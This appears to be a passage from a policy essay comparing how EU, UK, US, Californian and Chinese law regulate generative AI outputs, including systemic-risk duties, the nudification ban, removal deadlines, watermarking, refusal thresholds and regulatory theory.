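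The category also affects users' rights. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is partly an online platform, because paying users can publish customised versions of it, called custom GPTs, for anyone to find. Under the Digital Services Act, services that store users' information must let people report illegal content, and platforms must also handle complaints about removals. It is unclear whether search engines count as services of this kind, so designating ChatGPT only as a search engine may not give users those rights.

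OpenAI will also have to decide when a change to the model counts as a critical new feature that needs its own assessment before launch. Slaughter and May observe that risk assessment could be more dynamic for AI companies because their systems change so quickly. A model update may greatly change the answers to dangerous questions without adding a visible feature, as Stamatis and colleagues found when they compared GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2. Companies that count only new buttons and menus as features could leave the most important changes unassessed.

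### Duties on the companies that build models

The AI Act regulates the model separately from any service built on it. All providers of general-purpose AI models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. The law presumes that a model has the "high-impact capabilities" needed for this category if its training used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

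Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including red-teaming;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

A code of practice published in July 2025 adds detail, and its safety and security chapter sets out a cycle much like the one in platform law. The company writes a framework, identifies the risks, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead. It has to define its risk levels in advance, preferably in terms of what the model can do, and then report its reasoning and results to the AI Office. As with the benchmarks in a Digital Services Act audit, the company largely writes the standard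 by which others will judge it, although here the regulator sees that standard directly.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can use the code to demonstrate compliance. The code gives less certainty than Ofcom's safe harbour, because Article 55 grants a formal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow harmonised European standards.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

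California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their assessments. They generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

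California's SB 53 is less strict about safeguards than the EU's Article 55. Article 55 requires the provider to reduce the risk, while SB 53 mainly requires the developer to publish its plan and keep to it, so a developer with a weak but honest plan could comply.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot encouraged a thousand people to kill themselves in separate conversations, their deaths would not meet the definition, because each would be a separate incident.

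### Two meanings of systemic risk

The Digital Services Act and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but they define it differently, so a harm can meet one definition and not the other. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) compare the two in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. The Digital Services Act lists broad areas of harm and applies to services with enough users. The AI Act requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, to have a significant impact on the EU market, and to be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the products that other companies build with the model. The Digital Services Act is therefore concerned with harm that spreads between users, while the AI Act is concerned with harm that spreads from a model into products.

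Much depends on the word "specific". Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. Under the first, the whole category of risk must be unique to the most advanced models, which would exclude almost everything, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks. Under the third, the risk need only come from something that advanced models can do, such as writing text, which would include almost everything. They would prefer an open reading of this kind, but conclude that the law supports the second, under which the level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. If $p$ is the probability of harm and $s$ its severity, the test is roughly

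$$p_{\text{advanced}}\,s_{\text{advanced}} \gg p_{\text{older}}\,s_{\text{older}}.$$

Help with a biological weapon can pass this test, because a more capable model may give an attacker much more useful advice. Fake nude images may not, because an old image generator may make them as readily as a new one. The harm would then not be systemic in the AI Act's sense, however many women it affects.

Under this test, an improvement in accuracy can even weaken the case for regulation. Hacker and colleagues cite research in which GPT-3.5 invented information in 40 percent of cases and GPT-4 in 29 percent. Both models are now old, but it is still true that if newer models make fewer false statements, false statements are not a special risk of newer models. Hacker and colleagues see a narrow exception, because a more fluent model may make its errors more convincing and so more harmful.

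The code of practice narrows the practical focus further, to four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also consider other risks, including those to fundamental rights, when they identify what to assess, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that this indirect requirement will have much effect. The Commission's August announcement, however, included threats to fundamental rights alongside the four, so the AI Office may take a broader view.

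Several harms can therefore fall outside both laws' systemic risk duties. For example, a companion app with 2 million EU users that runs on a small model and does not search the web is far too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, and its model is not advanced enough for Article 55 of the AI Act. Neither law's systemic risk duties require anyone to assess whether the app encourages suicide. The same is true of a small app that makes fake nudes. Other rules may apply, including the AI Act's bans on some manipulative systems, but they don't require a general assessment of risk.

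Using a more powerful model would help only a little. Its provider would have duties under Article 55, but encouraging suicide is not one of the four specified risks unless it amounts to harmful manipulation. The code covers some of these cases after the fact by calling for an initial report within 10 days when a company learns or reasonably suspects that its model led to a death.

A different gap can arise when both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply. Under recital 118 of the AI Act, if a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, its provider should be presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. Hacker and colleagues argue that this presumption works only if the platform's assessment examines both the model and how the platform spreads its output. Otherwise, a platform team might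 assess the feed, assume that the model team has dealt with the model, and miss what happens when the two are combined.

### Which platform measures work in a private chat

A company with a duty to reduce risk still needs effective ways to reduce it. Many measures in Ofcom's codes depend on content staying where other people can find it. But an answer in a private chat reaches its only reader immediately, so the company has to do most of its risk reduction before the answer is sent.

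Developers can intervene at three points. The first is before training, when they can filter the data, for example by deleting known abuse images or instructions for making weapons. A model trained on filtered data can still combine lawful things it has learned, such as what children look like and what naked adults look like, into an illegal image. Filtering is also slow to correct, because a developer who finds a gap may have to train the model again.

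During later training, developers can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. They collect such requests, write or select good responses, and adjust the model to make those responses more likely. Harmful responses still have some probability, and a cleverly worded request can raise it. If the training is too broad, the model also refuses people who need help, such as someone asking how to cope with suicidal thoughts.

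Once the model is in use, separate software called a classifier can check requests and answers, and block those it flags as harmful. Developers can update a classifier much faster than they can retrain a model, but when harmful answers are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, of which 10 are illegal, and a classifier catches 90 percent of illegal answers while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of lawful ones. It catches 9 illegal answers and flags about 1,000 lawful ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms are correct. False alarms are less of a problem for a chatbot than for a platform, because a chatbot can often write a safer answer instead of deleting somebody's post. Sending every alarm to a human moderator would be expensive and would expose many private conversations.

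The code for the AI Act lists all three techniques as examples of safeguards. Some of Ofcom's newer platform measures also suit chatbots better. The search for unidentified child sexual abuse images that Murray announced in November could in principle cover a generator's output as well as users' uploads, and the recommended bans apply to users who "generate" or share such material.

| Platform measure | In a private chat | Nearest equivalent |
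|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Mostly fails. The user has already seen the answer, and deleting it does not make the next one safer. It still works for shared links and published custom chatbots. | Refusal training, and a classifier that checks each answer before the user sees it |
| Hash matching | Works for known images that users upload. Fails for newly generated images, which have no hash in the database. | Hash matching of the training data, and classifiers that recognise new abusive images |
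| User reports | Works in part. A user can report a bad answer, but one who asked for an illegal image has little reason to, and the person shown in it may never know it exists. | Automated monitoring of conversations, and red-teaming |
| Recommender changes | Fails where there is no feed. | Changes to the behaviour that training rewards, and to the sources that a search-enabled chatbot selects |
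| Age checks | Works much as on a platform, but does nothing for adults. | None needed; the provider can also give children a more restricted version |
| User bans | Works against an account, but the user can open another or run a model on a private computer. | Refusal training and data filtering before a developer releases a model for download |

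## Laws that forbid or require particular outputs

A small app that makes fake nudes can fall outside the systemic risk duties in both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, but a separate EU rule has banned such apps, whatever their size, since 2 December 2026. This rule is one of a growing number of output rules for generative AI, which differ mainly in what triggers them. Some apply when a company supplies a particular kind of system, others when a person reports a stored image, when a model produces any output, or when a model fails a test.

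### The EU ban on systems that make abusive images

Regulation 2026/1744 added the ban to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices in Article 5. The European Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. Much of the regulation delays or simplifies other parts of the AI Act, so the vote is a poor guide to support for the ban.

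In the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Act forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates either of two kinds of material. Point (ba) covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activities, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is irrelevant.

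Read alone, those words might outlaw almost every capable image generator, since a determined user can probably get such a picture out of most of them. Paragraph 1a therefore limits the ban on supplying a system to two situations:

- generating the material is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design, training or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

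A nudification app, which turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, falls under the purpose test. A filter that stops some of the abuse doesn't make the app lawful. Recital 12 allows for an app that makes nude images of consenting adults, but its provider needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent.

The word "realistic" describes the person, not the scene, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a politician on the moon but not a cartoon. The ban generally does not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini, because it does not reveal intimate parts. It also generally does not cover brightening an existing nude photograph, because that does not reveal more of the body.

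The AI Act defines a deployer as whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. A schoolboy who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home therefore probably does not break the Act, though he may well commit a crime under national law. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app to make such material, which seems too broad.

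The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so a nudification app with €1 million in revenue risks at most €70,000. Losing access to the European market may be the greater threat to such a business.

National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. People can complain to them or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that in the week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

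On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. This process duty puts pressure on the companies that help people find apps that the output rule bans.

### Why the safeguards test resembles a process duty

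The purpose test is rarely relevant to a general-purpose image generator, because its provider did not design it to undress people in images. The provider's liability depends on the product's safeguards.

Suppose a company has trained its generator to refuse requests for fake nudes, added classifiers, tested the result and closed each gap it found. If a user discovers a new trick and makes one fake nude of a colleague, the company is probably not in breach, provided it corrects the problem once it learns of it. A second company that has released a generator without safeguards is already in breach if an ordinary user could readily obtain the same image, even if nobody has misused the generator yet. Liability follows the same pattern under a process duty.

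The safeguards in recital 12 would also suit a risk management plan. They include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, restrictions on use, abuse detection and a way to report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output. The word "demonstrably" gives providers a strong reason to keep test results.

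This recital is in some tension with the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. A filter that cuts successful requests from 20 percent to 1 percent greatly reduces the likelihood of the output, but few people would say it reliably prevents it. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles. Neither the recital nor the article gives an acceptable failure rate.

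"Reproducible" is similarly open to interpretation. An inspector could use the generator to try to undress photographs of 1,000 consenting adult volunteers. If it produced 200 nudes, the outcome would clearly be reproducible. If it produced one, the provider could argue that the result was a fluke, although at that rate a service that handles ten million such requests would produce about 10,000 nudes. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

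Testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse material is legally harder, because if it can, the test itself creates an illegal image. Recital 13 allows such red-teaming where national law provides a defence. The UK faced the same difficulty, and in November 2025 ministers proposed letting authorised testers, including AI developers and child protection charities, check models without committing an offence.

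Open models, which anyone can download and alter, raise a further problem. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a research and advocacy organisation, had argued in April that companies with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text largely accepts this, and recital 12 makes the necessary corrections depend on how a company distributes its system. A user who spends weeks retraining an open model on pornography has surely made a "significant technical modification", but it is less obvious whether a user who downloads and installs a small add-on file in two minutes has done so. If not, the original developer may have to guard against add-ons written by others.

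Unlike the duties in the Online Safety Act, the ban does not require a written risk assessment. A provider with excellent safeguards and no paperwork could comply, although it would struggle to prove that it had. The remedy can also be harsher, because a system that fails the test is a prohibited product.

### British offences for tools made for abuse

The UK's new offence on image generators is closer to the EU's purpose test. The Crime and Policing Act makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a child sexual abuse image generator, meaning something made or adapted to create such images. The offence carries up to five years in prison. Ministers amended the clauses so that the offence would work consistently across the country, according to the UK Parliament record of a debate on 2 March 2026.

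This definition covers an open model that somebody has retrained on abuse images, but not a general-purpose generator that fails to refuse requests for such images, because nobody made or adapted the generator for that use. The offence therefore has no equivalent of the EU's safeguards test.

Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords and a campaigner for children's online safety, tried to fill this gap by proposing a duty to assess the risk that a system could generate abuse images. She lost by 145 votes to 121, according to UK Parliament. Ministers had also promised in January to use the Bill against companies that supply tools designed to make intimate images of adults without their consent, so that measure too would depend on a tool's purpose.

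### Removing an image within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, signed into law in May 2025, requires websites and apps that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or their representative. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These duties have applied since May 2026. They cover real photographs and realistic fakes, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces them. The UK has adopted the same deadline, though ministers described the duty as having systems designed to meet it.

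ComplexDiscovery's *Three jurisdictions, two weeks* contrasts these rules, which cover content that somebody has already posted, with the EU's attempt to act earlier, on the systems that generate it. The difference matters for chatbots and private image generators. Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague and saves it on his phone. She doesn't know it exists, and no platform is hosting it, so there is nothing to remove. If he posts it and she finds it three weeks later, the 48 hours begin only when she sends her request, and the deadline binds only the platform where he posted the image, not the generator that made it.

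For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity images and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who were "depicted in or associated with" such material. The headline figure of one in six female members needs care, because only eight were shown in manipulated images that were still online. Others appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait, or in search records that might not lead to any image.

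The study is more useful for showing where removal rules fall short. Shultz and colleagues object that EU law acts after the harm, depends on victims to find the images, and places its strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small, often offshore sites. A removal deadline would address none of these problems, but it would help a victim who finds her picture on a platform that obeys the law. Checking compliance would also be far simpler than deciding whether a company's safeguards were reasonable, because a regulator would need only the times of the request and the removal.

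### Labels on every output

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a "machine-readable format" so that software can detect them as artificial. Article 50(4) requires deployers who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, though for an evidently artistic or satirical work they can do so in a way that does not spoil it. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

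Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, and the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies. The Commission has published free, optional icons for visible labels.

A company can mark every picture without knowing what it shows, so a marking duty suits an unlimited range of outputs far better than a ban on particular content, which requires software to interpret each output. The mark can be a record of origin attached to the image file or a pattern hidden in its pixels. Text is harder to mark because it has no pixels, and copying it into another document removes any attached record.

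One solution is to bias the lottery by which a model chooses its words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described such a method in 2023. Before each draw, the software uses the preceding text and a key to place, say, half of all tokens on a "green" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly. A reader notices nothing, but a detector that has the key can count the green tokens. If $g$ of the $n$ tokens in a text are green, the detector calculates

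$$s=\frac{g-n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

A 200-token text written by a person would have about 100 green tokens by chance. If the detector finds 140, $s$ is about 5.7, a score that chance would produce less than once in 10 million texts. If a 10-token reply has 7 green tokens, $s$ is only about 1.3, which is little evidence of a watermark. Paraphrasing can also weaken the watermark because it replaces many of the tokens.

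Article 50 allows for such limits. The marking must be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", considering the cost and the state of the art. Leaving out the mark is a clear breach, but if a user removes it, compliance depends on whether the provider used a good enough method. The 2026 regulation also amended paragraph 7, under which the Commission assesses whether following a code of practice on marking is enough to comply. If the code proves inadequate, the Commission can set common rules.

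A label can stop viewers from believing that a fake is real, which helps when a forged video shows a politician taking a bribe. It does little for a woman whose colleagues are sharing a nude image of her that they already know is fake. When the nudification ban took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that transparency about such images is "not nearly enough".

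### China's test thresholds

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 is the clearest example of a performance standard for what a chatbot says. Besides its general test for the 31 listed risks, it sets two thresholds for refusals. Testers check each threshold with at least 300 questions drawn from a separate bank of at least 500.

| Question bank | What the model should do | Threshold | In a sample of 300 |
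|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions | Answer without any of the listed risks | At least 90 percent acceptable | At least 270 acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | Refuse | At least 95 percent refused | At least 285 refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | Answer | At most 5 percent refused | At most 15 refusals |

The general test calls for a sample of at least 1,000 questions, so the figure of 270 is only for comparison. A model that refused every question, or answered every question, would meet only one of the two refusal thresholds. To meet both, a model has to distinguish the questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

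The letter T in the standard's name marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but Chinese regulators have relied on such tests when they review chatbots before public release. Under China's 2023 *Interim Measures* on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter, even if its model passed the tests. China therefore tolerates some failures when it tests the model but applies a much stricter rule to what the finished service produces. How much a pass rate proves depends on how well the test questions represent what users ask.

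### The contest in the House of Lords

On 18 March 2026, the House of Lords voted for both an output rule and a process duty for chatbots. According to UK Parliament records, peers voted 203 to 148 for Baroness Kidron's amendment to create new criminal offences, defeating the government, and later that day voted 83 to 64 for the government's rival power to extend the Online Safety Act.

Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* reproduces Kidron's clause. It would have made it an offence to "create, supply, or otherwise make available an AI chatbot which produces" any of three kinds of content:

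- language that promotes terrorism or real-world violence, or offers tactics or targets for it;
- content that threatens national security;
- content that encourages activity threatening public safety.

The same clause contained two process offences. A company would commit the first by supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk that it would produce such content, and the second by releasing a chatbot without taking steps to mitigate or manage a risk the company had identified. Each carried up to five years in prison.

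RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that related amendments applied a longer list of harmful content for users under 18, including pornography and encouragement of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A chatbot that encouraged a 40-year-old to commit suicide would probably have fallen outside the offences.

Kidron argued that families needed protection at once. The parents of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American who took his own life after becoming attached to a chatbot, had visited Parliament two weeks earlier. She pointed out that British parents in the same position would have no authority to turn to, because Ofcom has no duty to deal with individual complaints and the police do not regard a chatbot as a person who can commit a crime. She also cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten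 chatbots would help a user plan a shooting.

She objected that the government's power did not define a chatbot, covered only illegal content and relied on an enforcement system that was already too slow. She told peers that the system had produced one fine, of £55,000. This understated Ofcom's record, because the regulator had announced a £1 million fine against the pornography company AVS Group in December 2025. Both fines were still small compared with the legal maximum.

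Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, replied that the government shared her aim and disagreed only about "the most effective and enforceable way in practice". Extending the Online Safety Act would let one regulator apply one coherent scheme, but it would not give parents a way to complain or bring a case.

The Commons rejected Kidron's amendments. The government offered instead to report on its progress by the end of the year, which Kidron called "process not action". She then asked the Lords to insist on her version, according to Parallel Parliament. The government's approach prevailed, and the Act does not contain the offences she proposed.

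On 2 March peers rejected Kidron's proposal for a risk assessment duty on abuse images, but on 18 March they accepted a clause that combined a strict output offence with a similar duty. These votes do not show a settled preference for output rules. Peers may have accepted the clause more out of support for "doing something about chatbots" than because of any theory of regulation.

### Could a general-purpose model obey a strict offence?

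Lord Clement-Jones, who supported Kidron, described her proposals as "strict offences" in a speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The first offence had no exception for a company that took every sensible precaution. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, and each has an independent probability $p$ of containing forbidden content. The probability of at least one breach in $n$ answers is

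$$1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-pn}.$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100 million, which is lower than anyone has shown for a general-purpose chatbot, the company still has about a 97 percent chance of committing the offence within a year. To have a 95 percent chance of avoiding the offence for a year, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 7 billion. Users who deliberately search for weaknesses would make that rate even harder to achieve.

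The wording adds to the difficulty because a translation of a terrorist leaflet for a historian, or a rousing speech for a novelist's warlord, could contain language that promotes violence. A company could comply by limiting its chatbot to fixed replies on a few subjects, such as train times, but the chatbot would no longer be general-purpose.

Courts might have softened the offence by requiring proof that a company knew its chatbot would produce the content. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), Britain's highest court quashed the conviction of a woman whose tenants had smoked cannabis without her knowledge, and held that serious crimes normally require a guilty mind unless Parliament makes the contrary clear. Requiring knowledge might not have helped much, because every large developer knows that its model will sometimes fail. A judge could also have read "produces" to mean "regularly produces",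 as in "a factory that produces faulty brakes". The offence would then have depended on a failure rate that Parliament had not set.

Prosecutors would also have had discretion, and surely few would have charged a company over one sentence in a billion. But companies would then have been bound in practice by whatever prosecutors considered bad enough to charge, a standard they could not have looked up.

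British law has a well-tested compromise in the Food Safety Act 1990, which makes it an offence to sell food that fails safety requirements but lets a seller escape conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. A similar defence would have made Kidron's offence workable for a general-purpose model and brought it close to the EU's safeguards test. The important difference is that the company would have to prove that it was careful, whereas a regulator that alleges a breach of a process duty usually has to prove that the company was not.

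The clause's process offences, by contrast, were too easy to avoid. A company that had identified a risk only had to take "steps to mitigate or manage" it, and the clause did not require those steps to be adequate. Read literally, the clause might have let a provider avoid a process offence by adding a weak filter, while no general-purpose provider could be sure of avoiding the output offence.

### Free expression

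Strict output rules give companies a reason to block lawful material, and a company whose executives could go to prison for a violation will accept many unnecessary refusals. The problem can be worse for a chatbot than for a social network. Someone whose post is removed can complain and point to the post, but someone whose request is refused has no answer to point to and may not know whether another wording or another chatbot would have produced one.

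The main free-speech objection in the Lords, however, was to the government's process approach. In Parallel Parliament's *Debate between Lord Alton of Liverpool and Lord Young of Acton* (2026), Lord Young, director of the Free Speech Union, opposed the power to amend the Online Safety Act. He warned that "illegal AI-generated content" could include anything "grossly offensive", because sending such a message over a public network is a crime in Britain. He cited a man sentenced to eight weeks in prison for reposting three memes. He also feared that ministers might require companies to scan chatbot conversations on people's own devices.

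His fear of scanning was speculative, but his point about definitions is sound. A process duty to reduce illegal content is only as narrow as the criminal law that defines that content. If the law is vague, a company has to build its filter around a vague definition.

In recital 14 of the new regulation, the EU answers the free-expression objection by calling the nudification ban "closely tailored". It reasons that the ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that increase nudity or explicitness, and excludes consensual images. For systems with other purposes, the law requires safeguards to be reasonable, not perfect. This reply is persuasive for the ban itself, because few lawful purposes require a lifelike nude of a real person who has not agreed to it, and the recital protects medical uses and non-realistic art.

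Generators will still refuse to make some lawful images. They cannot judge consent from a photograph any better than a moderator can, so the easiest policy is to refuse all nude images of real people, even when a human model asks for pictures of herself. That loss seems small enough to accept, but the same reasoning would not justify Kidron's ban on encouraging activity that "threatens public safety", which might cover advice on joining an unauthorised protest or defending oneself in a fight.

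The Take It Down Act increases platforms' incentive to remove lawful images. A platform risks penalties if it fails to act on a valid removal request, but the Act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no procedure for contesting the request. A politician could therefore report an embarrassing but lawful photograph, and a cautious platform would have little reason to examine the claim closely.

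China's 5 percent ceiling on wrongful refusals offers a more direct remedy, since testers can check compliance by asking lawful questions and counting the refusals. Other countries could use the same method with their own questions. The Chinese question bank covers ordinary topics such as health and geography, but it also covers the country's political system and heroes, on which the authorities hold strong views, and a model could pass by always giving the official account.

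## What theory predicts about each approach

China's limit on wrongful refusals works because testers can count refusals. Theorists of regulation say the main reasons for preferring one kind of rule to another include ease of measurement, the cost of applying the rule, and whether victims are likely to sue. Computer scientists have also proved limits on what a company can guarantee through filters and training, however much it spends.

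### Results, methods or management

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and producing outputs, and matches a kind of regulation to each stage. Management-based regulation applies to planning. It requires the company to study its own risks and draw up procedures to control them, much as a process duty does. Technology-based regulation applies to acting and prescribes a method, such as hash matching. Performance-based regulation applies to outputs and sets a result to achieve or avoid. It includes both performance standards and output rules, since an output rule in effect sets a failure limit of zero.

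The choice depends on what the government can find out cheaply:

- If it can measure the harm, it should set a performance standard and let each company find the cheapest way to meet it.
- If companies work in similar ways and their technology is stable, it can identify a good method and require everyone to use it.
- If neither condition holds, it should consider management-based regulation.

Meat inspection is an example of this reasoning. American inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is poor at detecting bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to identify the points in production where they could control contamination, set a limit for each point and monitor it.

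Coglianese and Lazer assume that companies generally know better than governments how to reduce the harm they cause, but lack the motive to do so. They also warn that management-based regulation has only potential benefits, because a regulator still has to make companies plan in good faith and carry out their plans. This is a serious difficulty because the theory recommends process duties where harm is hard to measure, and there the regulator will also struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one.

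The assumption that the company knows best is also weaker for generative AI. Reed and colleagues point out that the developer of a model knows its weaknesses but not how people will use it, while a business that builds a product on the model may know its users but not the model's weaknesses. If a small firm runs a companion app on another company's model, neither company knows everything needed for a good risk assessment. A process duty on the app company would miss part of the problem unless the developer also had to share what it knew.

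### Three outputs compared

The criteria give different answers for sexual images of real people, encouragement of suicide and political bias.

| Output | Can a regulator measure it? | Are companies' methods similar and stable? | What the criteria favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people without consent | Mostly. Testers can use photographs of volunteers and count the nudes that a generator produces. | Yes for matching known images, no for generators | A performance standard for generators, and prescribed matching for platforms |
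| Encouragement of suicide | Partly. Clinicians can grade an answer, but harm may build up over weeks of conversation. | No | A performance standard for clear cases, and a process duty for the rest |
| Political bias | Only after somebody has chosen a definition | No | A process duty, but only by default |

The large chatbots work in much the same way at any given time, but Coglianese and Lazer also require stability over time. Developers change their safeguards with each generation of models, so a law that prescribed the best filter of 2023 would probably hold companies back today. Hash matching has changed much less, so it is a better candidate for a legal requirement.

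For suicide, a regulator would have to measure a proxy. Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers to dangerous questions rather than deaths or even encouragement. Coglianese and Lazer accept a proxy if it correlates well with the harm, but a company with a target to meet will improve the proxy in the cheapest way. It might refuse to discuss suicide at all, so the target needs to come with a limit on wrongful refusals, like the one China sets.

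Political bias is difficult for a different reason. Testers can measure it in several ways, but people disagree about which one captures bias. One tester could ask a chatbot for a poem praising the leader of each main party and check whether it refuses more often for one party. Another could compare its answers with the spread of public opinion, and a third could check them against the evidence. If one party makes more false claims than another, a model that scores well on accuracy will look biased to anyone who measures equal treatment.

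Coglianese and Lazer take the public goal as given, so their theory cannot settle that disagreement. A process duty would leave the decision to the company and an output rule would leave it to the government, and neither option is attractive. The most defensible rule would probably be a narrow one about paired requests, such as those for the two poems, because people with opposed politics could at least agree on whether the chatbot had refused.

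### Clear rules and vague standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a law a rule if lawmakers settle its content before anyone acts, and a standard if a court or regulator settles its content afterwards. The 48-hour deadline for removing images is a rule, and a duty to take "reasonable" measures is a standard. A performance standard with a number in it is a rule in this sense, despite its name. Rules usually take more work to create than standards, but less to interpret and apply.

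The trade-off depends on how often people have to apply the law. If a rule costs $C$ more to create than a standard and saves $s$ each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper after $n$ applications when

$$ns>C.$$

If the rule costs an extra £5 million to write and saves £500 in legal advice each time, it pays for itself after 10,000 uses.

Engineers and their advisers interpret the law when they design a safeguard or release a model, not each time a chatbot gives an answer. So $n$ is much closer to the number of releases than to the number of answers, and the case for rules is weaker than the volume of answers may suggest. Technical change further weakens the case, because lawmakers must incur $C$ again whenever a rule goes out of date. Kaplow's theory therefore favours rules for tasks that recur in the same form, such as removing a reported image, and standards for new dangers.

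Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. This matters most for small companies. A firm of ten people can follow a list of measures, but it may have little idea what a court will later consider proportionate. On this view, Ofcom's codes are a sensible compromise, because Parliament wrote a standard and Ofcom turns part of it into rules that it can revise without a new Act.

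The distinction between rules and standards applies to both conduct and content. A duty to file a risk assessment by 1 March is a rule, and a ban on content that "threatens public safety" is close to a standard. Switching from process duties to output rules therefore does not necessarily make the law clearer.

### Liability after the harm

The law can make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, instead of requiring precautions in advance. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations for choosing between these approaches. Liability has an advantage if companies understand the risks better than the regulator does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It also tends to cost less to administer, since courts become involved only when something goes wrong. Regulation has the advantage if companies could not pay for all the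 harm they cause, or if their victims are unlikely to sue.

The careful company described earlier has a chatbot that encourages suicide about a hundred times a month. Suppose each of these answers causes £50,000 of harm on average, and a better safeguard would halve their number at a cost of £2 million a month. If the company had to pay for all the harm, the safeguard would save it £2.5 million a month, so the company would buy it. If only one victim in 20 sued successfully, the safeguard would save only £125,000 a month, and the company would not buy it.

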